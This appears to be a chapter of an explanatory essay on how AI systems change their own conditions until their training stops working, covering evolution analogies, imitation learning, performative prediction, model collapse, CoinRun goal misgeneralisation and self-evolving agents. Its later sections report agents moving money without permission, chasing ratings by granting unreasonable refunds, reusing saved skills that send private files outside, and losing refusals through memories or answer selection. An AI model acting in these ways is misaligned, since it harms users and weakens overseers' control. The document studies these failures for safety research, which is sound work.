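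Drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. The blink reflex produces one action, whereas curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out most of what to do from what they know. For most of history nobody could rid the world of a disease. Then, within a few generations of learning how diseases spread, people ran vaccination campaigns across whole continents and eradicated smallpox. An observer who saw only their behaviour might have thought that humans had acquired a new drive.

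An ancient Babylonian who had lost a child to smallpox would have understood the campaign to eradicate the disease, and probably welcomed it. This counts in favour of robust generalisation, because the drive behind the campaign led to something that earlier people would have wanted. But the fear of enemies is just as old and just as easy to understand, and it led to hydrogen bombs. Even when a drive stays the same and remains easy to understand, new knowledge can lead people to act on it in ways that have very different consequences.

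*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges the human record by population size instead. Intelligence greatly increased human fitness, and if it commonly turned species against reproduction, we should find traces of intelligent animals that built civilisations and then died out for lack of offspring. No one has found any. But no other species seems to have reached the stage where this could happen, so we can't infer from the lack of traces how often it ends badly. The enormous growth in human numbers still counts against the idea that a break must come quickly.

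The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2025 that the pessimistic argument proves too much. If we can't trust minds formed in one set of circumstances to behave acceptably in another, we should fear any large change of circumstances. Our descendants will live in conditions very unlike ours, and their values may drift far from what we would choose, so by the same argument we would have to fear them as well as AI.

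Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that descendants start with human brains and grow up among human parents, which limits how far they can drift in a few generations, and that no generation has been able to do without everyone else. These differences between descendants and AI systems matter less over thousands of years, especially if people learn to redesign their brains, and someone who accepts the argument might conclude that distant descendants are a risk too. Hanson's objection works better against the simpler claim that changed circumstances are enough to make disaster likely. Most people kept caring about their children through the arrival of farming, cities and industry. Pessimists therefore need separate reasons to think that an AI system's drives would start further from ours, or that its power would make small differences matter more.

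### What evolution did that training does not

Nate Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for a rapid gain in ability that outpaces a system's good behaviour. Human history looks like an example, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft with hardly any change in their genes. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this rapid gain happened for reasons specific to evolution.

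The animals of one generation learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of steps of learning between them. When they die, nearly everything they learned is lost. Their genes then change slightly, and the next generation starts again. A simple calculation shows what happened when humans began to keep more of what they learned. Suppose that each generation learns 100 units of useful knowledge and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows:

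knowledge of this generation = r × knowledge of the last + 100

If r is 0.1, knowledge settles at about 111 units. If r is 0.99, it can reach 10,000. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. Pope thinks other animals are stuck at a low ceiling because they already pass on about as much as their means of teaching allow. Human culture raised the ceiling, and ability rose sharply.

AI training has no comparable store of wasted learning, because developers keep a system's learned settings instead of wiping them after each small adjustment. If Pope is right, we shouldn't expect AI systems to make a sudden jump for the reason humans did. This argument is only about speed, and slower gains make early warnings more likely. But a system that gains power slowly can still change its surroundings until its dispositions no longer work, much as French births fell slowly and families still ended up small.

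Another of Pope's points does bear on self-made surroundings. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he says that to repeat the human case, developers would have to create a learner inside their system whose own standard of success left out human values, give it billions of times more learning than the outer training process, and let it run unsupervised. The second condition concerns speed. The first and third describe how people came to want things that no longer served fitness. Selection built the brain's reward system but could not intervene while each person learned from it.

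People learn to like ice cream in the modern environment, when their brains' old reward system responds to eating it. Pope therefore sees the human case as a new round of training that rewards the "wrong" behaviour, rather than as a finished mind meeting new conditions. He thinks developers can avoid the equivalent by not rewarding AI systems for bad actions. This advice comes up again in the discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

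This is a good objection to treating ice cream as evidence about a system that has stopped learning, but it is weaker for a system that keeps learning after release. Developers can check the rewards they hand out themselves, but once a system acts in the world, its experience depends partly on its own actions. If it or its successors learn from that experience, they are in something like the human position. Their surroundings are new and partly their own work, and an old standard of success determines which of their new habits grow stronger. Whether the human case is relevant to AI therefore depends on who controls the learning after release. The advice also doesn't address a planner like Mink, whose harmful options no one ever rewarded.

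Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope dismisses the human record too completely. He argues that if an imaginary car company run by alien clowns made dangerous cars, that would still be evidence about whether to trust other companies to notice obvious hazards. Pope replies that it would be evidence only if the same causes were at work in those companies. He accepts that evolution and AI development share some causes, but denies that they share the ones that matter here. They seem to share at least one of those, since both strengthen what worked in past conditions and neither can directly select for what will work in conditions that don't yet exist.

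### Surroundings that keep a disposition working

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that a capable system would end up in unfamiliar surroundings. It might instead use its power to make its surroundings more familiar. Niche construction would then protect the trained dispositions, as a heated flat protects a body that evolved in a warm climate.

The most developed theory of this kind comes from the *free-energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a general account of how living things persist. It starts from surprise, which has a precise definition:

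surprise = −ln p(o)

Here o is what the agent observes and p(o) is the probability its model of the world gives to that observation. Something the agent thought 90% likely has a surprise of 0.11, and something it thought 10% likely has a surprise of 2.30. An agent usually can't calculate p(o) exactly, because many hidden causes could lie behind each observation. Free energy is a quantity it can calculate, and it works like this:

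free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs about hidden causes

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and an agent that reduces its free energy limits how surprised it can be. The theory also treats preferences as expectations. An animal that needs to be warm "expects" warmth, meaning its model gives cold a low probability, and it moves until its observations match that expectation.

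An agent can reduce surprise by changing its model or by changing the world. Suppose a walker expects 90% of paths to be clear, but only half of them are. Her average surprise is 1.20. If she lowers her estimate to half, it falls to 0.69. If she keeps her estimate and clears paths until 90% are open, it falls to 0.33, because the world is now more predictable as well as closer to what she expected.

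In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Jelle Bruineberg, Erik Rietveld and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to niche construction. They simulated an agent learning its way to a fixed destination. In some simulations its movements also wore paths into the ground, as people do when they cut across a lawn, although the agent did not model this effect. The agent and its environment gradually came to match each other, and which of them changed more depended on their relative inertia. An agent that learns quickly on hard ground learns the existing layout, while one that learns slowly on soft ground reshapes the layout to fit its habits.

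A powerful AI system with fixed dispositions could change its surroundings to suit them. Suppose training has given an assistant a tendency to work from clear instructions and to check its results with a person. It might organise an office so that instructions arrive in a standard form and someone is always available to check its work. This would make its surroundings more like its training and reduce the distribution shift. This fits the field evidence that selection from constructed conditions is weaker and steadier than other selection. The simulation is weaker support, because it shows that the process can happen in a small artificial world where the designers chose the agent's destination.

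An agent that builds in this way preserves whatever disposition it has, whether or not anyone intended it. The theory explains how an agent fits its surroundings to its expectations, but not which expectations training will produce. People are a major source of surprise, so an assistant that has learned only to expect approval from "the supervisor" could make its surroundings more predictable by replacing a moody human supervisor with another AI system. It would be repairing its surroundings by its own standard, much as couples who are content with two children judge their families by theirs.

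An AI system would also stabilize only what it tracks, just as a beaver ignores a silent leak. It could keep its working conditions constant while its by-products changed something people needed.

If training produces the intended dispositions, making its surroundings familiar should help a system keep them working. But the same process makes a fault from training, such as a tendency to flatter, harder to find. A chatbot that gradually gathers users who enjoy flattery will receive fewer complaints about it, so its developers will have less reason to look for a problem.

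## Self-induced distribution shift in machine learning

Mink plans its changes to the world, but a system can also change the situations it encounters without planning to. A program that steers a car affects what its camera records next, and a traffic forecast can change the traffic. Researchers have analyzed several of these feedback loops mathematically and tested them on small systems, which provides firmer evidence than an invented chatbot can.

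### Copying a careful driver

*Imitation learning* trains a system to copy an expert. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, developers train the system to predict the expert's recorded actions from what the expert saw. If the expert is a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings contain almost no examples of a car near the verge. A system that drifts there has few examples to copy, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

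Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get, using a result that Ross and Bagnell had already published. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs at most 1, and that the system errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. The system's extra cost, compared with the expert's, is then at most

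T²ε

In a task of T steps with an error rate of ε, the chance that the system makes a mistake at some point is at most Tε. A mistake can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε. If a mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the limit would be Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the first limit is 100 and the second is 1. The first limit is uninformative here because a 100-step task can't have more than 100 spoiled steps.

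Even a system that never recovers from a mistake would do better than that limit. If its first mistake makes every later step wrong, it has a 63% chance of making a mistake during the 100 steps and gets 37 of them wrong on average, 37 times as many as a system that recovers at once.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect corrections in the situations the learner itself reaches. In their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), developers first train a system on the expert's demonstrations and then let it drive. The expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add her answers to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, the data cover the system's typical mistakes.

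DAgger's extra cost is at most roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a drive of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, u might be 5 on a wide road, where the expert could soon steer back to the middle, and the limit would be 5. On a cliff road, one wrong turn could add 100 to the total cost, and the limit would be 100. Corrections therefore help only where recovery is possible.

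### Do errors always build up?

The T²ε result takes the error rate per step as given, but longer demonstrations also give a system more to learn from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, for cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, this extra data can cancel the extra harm from longer tasks. This loss penalises a system heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did.

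Their argument treats each run as a whole. The system and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation go through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. If that chance is 1%, the system loses at most 1% of the highest possible total reward, however many steps the task has.

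This result holds only if the system could learn the expert's behaviour. The system must also use the same learned parameters at every step, as most modern systems do, rather than a separate rule for each step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between the copy and the expert.

When the system is too simple to represent the expert, errors can build up again. This matters for language models, which write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and use each token as input for the next. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trained model's error, as a multiple of the error of the best model of the same kind, can grow in proportion to the length of the text, and that no variant of next-token training avoids this. Another method could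 in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that a system's inability to represent the expert may be a more fundamental cause of growing errors than a shortage of demonstrations.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. In each round of training, the model worked on summaries that a different model had written, so it was outside its training distribution when it ran on its own summaries. This shift was worse at the later stages. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they found that more training on the short sections generally improved the summaries one level up. The model still produced sensible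 summaries of whole books, although they often left out important details.

Experts also make mistakes. If an expert errs at random on 10% of steps, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 is free of errors, so recordings rarely show the late stages of a task that has gone well so far. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that a system that learns only from such recordings may need exponentially more of them as the task gets longer. If the system can attempt the task itself and ask the same fallible expert about each situation it reaches, the number needed grows only with the square of the task's length. Some language model developers already do this by having one model write answers and another, usually stronger, model score them token by token.

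### Robots that can't copy exactly

A chess program can copy an expert's move exactly, but a robot arm can only approximate the expert's force or angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the robot's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances normally die out on their own. If an error of 0.01 millimetres grew by 10% per step, it would reach about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

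Their proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The recordings aren't enough to tell the worlds apart, and actions that keep the robot steady in one can make it unstable in the other. The robot could stay steady in both by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the expert. In one of their simulations, doing nothing and moving at random both led to larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every trained policy.

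The result applies to fairly simple robot controllers and doesn't cover several common practices. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two of these practices can prevent exponential growth in error without further help from the expert. In *action chunking*, the robot carries out a short sequence of actions before looking again, which works where disturbances die out by themselves. Where they don't, developers can add random jolts to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries.

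Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanation for why chunking helps, which is that a robot that commits to several actions at once makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. On 90 simulated tasks, a robot that made a new decision at every step did at least as well as one that used chunking, as long as it acted on what it had seen several steps earlier. One likely reason is that an old observation doesn't yet show the robot's latest mistake, so a robot can sometimes do better by reacting less to changes it has caused.

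This avoids the problem without teaching the robot to recover. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that situations where errors clearly die out are uncommon, and recommends training robots explicitly on deviations they must recover from.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is prediction that influences its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, credits its founding to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the road gets congested.

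Developers fit a model to the data, the model's use changes the data, and the cycle repeats. This is the coupling in Lewontin's second pair of equations, with the model in place of the organism and the data in place of the environment.

Suppose a news site forecasts how many thousand people will read a story, and gives more space to stories with high forecasts. If θ is the forecast, average readership is

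10 + εθ

Here ε measures how strongly readership responds to the forecast and is no longer an error rate. The site starts with a forecast of 0, measures the average readership of such stories, uses that average as its next forecast, and repeats. A negative ε would mean that a high forecast reduces readership, just as forecasting that a road will be fast draws more cars to it and slows it.

| Round of refitting | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.2 | Forecast if ε = −0.5 |
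|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 6.9 |
| Eventually | 20 | Grows without limit | 6.7 |

With ε at 0.5, the forecast settles at 20, where it is right on average because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε at 1.2, each increase in the forecast raises readership by more than the increase itself, so the forecast is still too low after every refit. A real site would eventually run out of readers, but the formula shows how ordinary retraining can push a system away from the conditions it started in, even if no one intends it and the model can't plan.

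Where refitting does settle, the forecast can still be less accurate than it might be. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a *stable* model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an *optimal* model, which has the lowest error once we count its effect on the data. Suppose that ε is 0.5, and that higher forecasts also make readership steadier, so that its variance is 50 − θ. The average squared error is then

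(10 + 0.5θ − θ)² + 50 − θ

The expected squared error is 30 at the stable forecast of 20 and 29 at a forecast of 22. The forecast of 22 is too high by 1 on average, but outcomes vary less, which lowers the error by more than the bias raises it. A site that aimed only to minimize squared error would therefore do best by publishing forecasts it knew to be biased.

An observer may also find it hard to tell how much a system is changing its data. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, puts outside changes and changes caused by the system into one measure. She shows that the gap between a system's past performance and its performance on the next data can be as large as the sum of two terms:

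1/√T + average change in the data per step

T is the number of steps so far, and constants are left out. After 10,000 steps, the first term is 0.01. If the data shift by 0.05 per step on this measure, the second term dominates, and a longer record hardly helps. Zaichyk also proves that past performance may not be enough to detect the effect of the shift. The chatbot that gathers users who enjoy flattery may be an example, since its ratings could stay high throughout.

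### Learners that discover the trade

Whether a learner would find a trade-off like the forecast of 22 depends partly on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit tests" to study this.

In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected squared error on the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. This lowers the total error over the two rounds whenever that variance is more than 0.25.

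Ordinary training did not lead the learners to predict above 0.5, because each adjustment reduced the error on the current round, and a prediction above 0.5 increases that error. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of success but added *population-based training*, a form of *meta-learning*, in which an outer process improves how the learners learn. Several learners train side by side, and at intervals the outer process replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier rounds later, so the outer process copied them and the behavior spread.

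This works much like natural selection on niche construction. Adding the outer process turned a hidden incentive into one that the learners pursued.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The developers set the agent to count only the present round, so they intended it to defect. Ordinary agents defected, but agents under population-based training often cooperated, particularly in large populations with frequent copying.

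Population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when copying took place after every round, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer process also picks up a correlation between cooperation and reward. Cooperators tend to have higher rewards in the present round because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. Q-learning, a simpler learning method, seemed to pick up the same correlation without an outer process, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Developers therefore can't make a learner ignore its effects on the future just by leaving the future out of its score.

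Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article on a topic always increases the user's interest in that topic. Users also become more loyal to the site if the top article interests them, and less loyal if it doesn't. The readership was therefore bound to change, and the researchers wanted to know whether the training method affected how fast and how far.

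With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and it changed the mix of users faster and their interests both faster and further. By the end of most runs, all the users were of a single type. Among learners with the same accuracy, population-based training led to larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, and to smaller shifts below that. This is some evidence that better learners are more likely to exploit their influence, but it comes from one small simulation with invented users.

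They then tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that makes its surroundings easier to predict soon has to leave, and another learner gets the benefit. Similarly, selection for dam-building would weaken if beavers had to leave each new lake to unrelated beavers. In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its ordinary level, although with small populations and very frequent copying some agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping didn't work well in the news simulation, perhaps because all the copies were changing in similar ways, so moving a learner made little difference.

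### Models that inherit other models' text

People post text from language models on the web, and developers collect text from the web to train new models. This is a form of ecological inheritance, because machine-written text, like a beaver's lake, passes to others that had no part in making it.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models can get worse when they are trained mainly on the output of earlier models, a process they called *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. The text got worse, and by the ninth generation one passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

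When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs once in every 1,000 sentences, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The first such set has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, and once the phrase is gone, no later model can learn it. Small populations lose rare gene variants in the same way, through genetic drift. Larger training sets slow the loss, and fresh human text can bring lost phrases back, as migrants can bring lost variants back to a population. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, the models' performance declined much less.

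Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected, also in 2024, that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared training each generation only on new machine-generated data with training it on that data plus everything collected before. In a simple statistical model, if developers replace the data, the error from random noise grows by the same amount every generation, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large as after one. If they keep everything, generation n adds at most 1/n² as much error as the first did, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed a similar contrast.

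Research published in 2025 qualified both positions. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found, again in simplified models, that even a small fixed share of machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding all the real data.

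Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed that filtering can also prevent collapse. If a checker removes enough of the bad outputs before the next round of training, models can keep their quality even when the checker makes mistakes. Sceptics of niche construction theory say environments lack this kind of filter. But the filter keeps whatever the checker passes, so passing the check is a proxy for quality. A checker that passed confident answers more often, for example, could preserve grammar and arithmetic while making each generation more overconfident.

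### Losing the skill or keeping the wrong goal

A model that writes about jackrabbits in an article on churches has lost a skill, but an overconfident model may not have lost any. Arguments about AI risk often rely on the second kind of failure, in which a system stays competent but pursues something its developers didn't intend.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced a clear example with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agents still avoided monsters and jumped gaps, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to reach the end, which had been a perfect proxy for getting the coin during training. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels, the agents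 missed it much less often.

The agents kept their skill in the new levels, so their behavior there could distinguish between two aims that had looked the same in training. If they had fallen into the gaps, we would have learned little about what they pursued. "Aim" here means only that the agents reliably reached the end of the level, which a simple habit of moving right would also explain.

By contrast, a driving system that strays from the road usually becomes less able to do anything, including further damage to its surroundings. Collapsed language models are also easy to notice and of little use. The T²ε result and model collapse therefore show that systems can create conditions in which their training no longer works, but both results are weak evidence for a system like Mink, which would have to remain skilful throughout.

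Krueger and colleagues' learners kept their skill and caused the shift themselves, which brings them closer to Mink. But the outer process rewarded them during training for the effects of the shift, and they did not reveal a proxy that had previously looked like the intended goal when they changed their surroundings. Langosco and colleagues' agents did reveal such a proxy, but the experimenters caused that shift by moving the coin.

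Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests how a test could combine the two. Agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers supplied plenty of keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. This resembles the human taste for sugar, except that people filled their own shops with sugar, while the agents could not make keys.

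Researchers could give some agents a key-making tool that was absent from training and leave others without it. If the agents with the tool filled the maze with keys but left the chests shut, the changes they made would have revealed that they had learned the wrong goal. The agents without the tool would show how the same training worked in unchanged surroundings. A simple game-playing agent would probably ignore an unfamiliar tool, so the test needs an agent that can work out what a new tool does, such as a language-model agent that can already change its own memory or tools.

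## AI agents that change their own working conditions

A language model only produces text, but developers can connect it to tools that let it run code, send messages and save files. This makes it an *agent*, which acts, reads the results and then chooses its next step. Some of what it reads is its own earlier work, such as notes, programs and posts. An agent can therefore create working conditions that its training didn't cover.

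Most experiments on such agents leave the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. If an agent behaves differently once its memory fills up, deleting the memory should restore the old behaviour. The agent's trained dispositions would be the same throughout, but in the new conditions they would no longer produce the behaviour developers intended. To show that this has happened, researchers need to show that the agent created the new conditions, that it didn't merely become more or less skilful, and that it would have behaved as before without those conditions.

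### Outputs that return as inputs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that part of an objective can reinforce itself until it outweighs what the designer wanted. For example, if a website shows its most popular adverts in larger type, the larger type attracts more clicks, so an advert that was briefly popular by luck can remain the most popular.

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues found similar loops in language models after training. In one experiment, an agent wrote Twitter posts, then reread them and tried to make them more engaging. Over repeated rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another experiment, simulated tools returned error messages. For example, an agent that couldn't pay an invoice because the account was short of money might move money from another account without permission.

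In the Twitter experiment, the agent caused the shift because each draft became the starting point for the next. The first draft provides a baseline. But nothing suggests that the agent acquired a new aim, since it was instructed to seek engagement throughout and toxic posts happened to be engaging. In the invoice example, the error came from the simulator, so the agent was responding to an outside change.

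Repeatedly feeding an AI system its own output can transform that output, even when the system is only told to copy it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander writes that when people ask an AI system to copy a picture, then repeatedly ask it to copy the latest copy, the series usually ends with a caricature of a black person. He attributes this to a slight bias towards diversity. If each copy exaggerated some feature by 2%, nobody would notice the change from one copy to the next, but after 70 copies the feature would be four times as strong (1.02⁷⁰ ≈ 4).

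A feedback loop can also make an agent's behaviour worse suddenly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The agent stored its past cases with the ratings customers gave it, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got worse. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

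Here a rating is a proxy for good service, and the agent's own refund created the record that misled it. The experiment shows that one episode can change an agent's later behaviour. But the sample was only ten queries and a simulated customer supplied the rating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real customers.

### Memories of harmless work

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the usual kind of memory, in which an agent saves episodes that went well and later retrieves the ones most similar to its current task. This memory is a form of ecological inheritance, because later sessions have to work with what earlier ones saved.

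Shao and colleagues let a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent, which ran on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%.

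This comparison shows that adding the notes made the difference, but perhaps any long addition to the instructions would have distracted the model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with agents that built up memories from harmless web tasks only. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests, and in a separate condition replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that each agent carried out.

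| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the memories record how to get things done and contain no examples of refusing tasks. Retrieving more memories made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless. The agents' safety did not recover with experience, and it kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

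Some of the rise in completed harmful tasks came from greater skill. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the agent had tried to carry out the harmful request even without the memory, but failed because it formatted its commands incorrectly. The memory showed it the correct format. These made up at most 17% of the cases on the web, but between 18% and 39% in a simulated household. So the agents did become more willing to act in most cases, but counting completed harmful tasks overstates the change in willingness.

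When agents also encountered harmful tasks and remembered refusing them, they behaved more safely, but they then started to refuse harmless requests too. The memories seem to make an agent more likely to repeat what it did before, which helps only if the next task calls for the same response.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, describes a scenario in which agents drift as their memories grow. The scenario contains no measurements, but Zhao and colleagues' results make it more plausible that this drift could begin without anyone intending it.

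### Harmful habits that outlast their cause

Some agents save reusable procedures, called skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard set-up. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the files again, although it handles the same request safely without the skill.

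Mao and colleagues isolated the effect of skills by erasing everything else between tasks. They ran 25 sequences, each with nine harmful tasks, nine related harmless ones, then three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested four agents, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods of saving skills. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them did harm in the new session. On average, agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%.

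This need not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because the two groups measured different things. Zhao and colleagues gave harmful requests to agents with harmless memories, while Mao and colleagues gave harmless requests to agents with harmful memories. An agent could easily become more willing to follow harmful requests without becoming more likely to do harm unasked.

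In a separate test of two combinations, the agents did harm in 16% of the final tasks even before they had met any harmful ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5%. Their rate rose to 35% after three harmful tasks and 41% after nine. In all these tests an attacker started the shift by writing the harmful tasks, but the agent preserved the harmful procedure and applied it after the attacker had gone.

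*MemEvoBench* (2026) also separates memory from other causes, and reports that unsafe answers drop substantially when researchers remove the memory. But its researchers constructed the memories themselves. Shao and colleagues did the same when they tested seven leading models. They wrote 40 cases in which a certain response had usually earned good feedback. In one, a medical assistant that had been praised for reassuring people told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models behaved badly in more than 60% of the cases with the memories, and in none without them. These tests measure how agents respond to a misleading record, but not how often they would create one.

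Developers can filter what an agent keeps. Mao and colleagues tried three filters on an agent called OpenClaw:

| What the filter checks | Final tasks in which the agent did harm | Final tasks it completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Safety, with protection for useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The filter that considered only usefulness still removed more than half of the harm. Like people's repairs to their surroundings, it helped where usefulness and safety overlapped. The remaining harm is harder to remove because it is part of procedures that are otherwise useful, and the strictest safety filter also removed steps that the agent needed.

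### Tools and working arrangements

Agents also write their own tools and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and might lead the agent to write a tool, such as one to unpack compressed files. The second involved a security risk, such as a compressed file designed to overwrite other files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

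This looks more like a lack of skill than a change in disposition. To show that reusing tools is the cause, researchers would also need to know how often the same agents write insecure code when they start the second task from scratch. The agents were no better at judging other people's tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, even the most cautious model rejected only 7% of the projects. It rejected 69% when told to check whether each project was safe, so much of the problem was a failure to check.

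In another experiment, a search program rearranged how a system worked and kept the arrangements that did best on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the winning arrangement had a model write three answers and then choose one. The share of harmful requests that the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

The model may have been no more likely to comply on any single attempt than before. If each of the three attempts still has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step picks a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, the system refuses 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8%, which is close to what Shao and colleagues found. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request aren't independent. But the researchers found that the final step could favour more detailed answers, and refusals contain few details. Detail was a good proxy for quality on coding problems, but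 not on requests that the system should have refused.

### Conversations without people

When two copies of a model talk to each other, nearly everything each copy reads comes from the other. Anthropic ran 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long, for the system card of Claude Opus 4 (2025), its report on tests of the model. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the end most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

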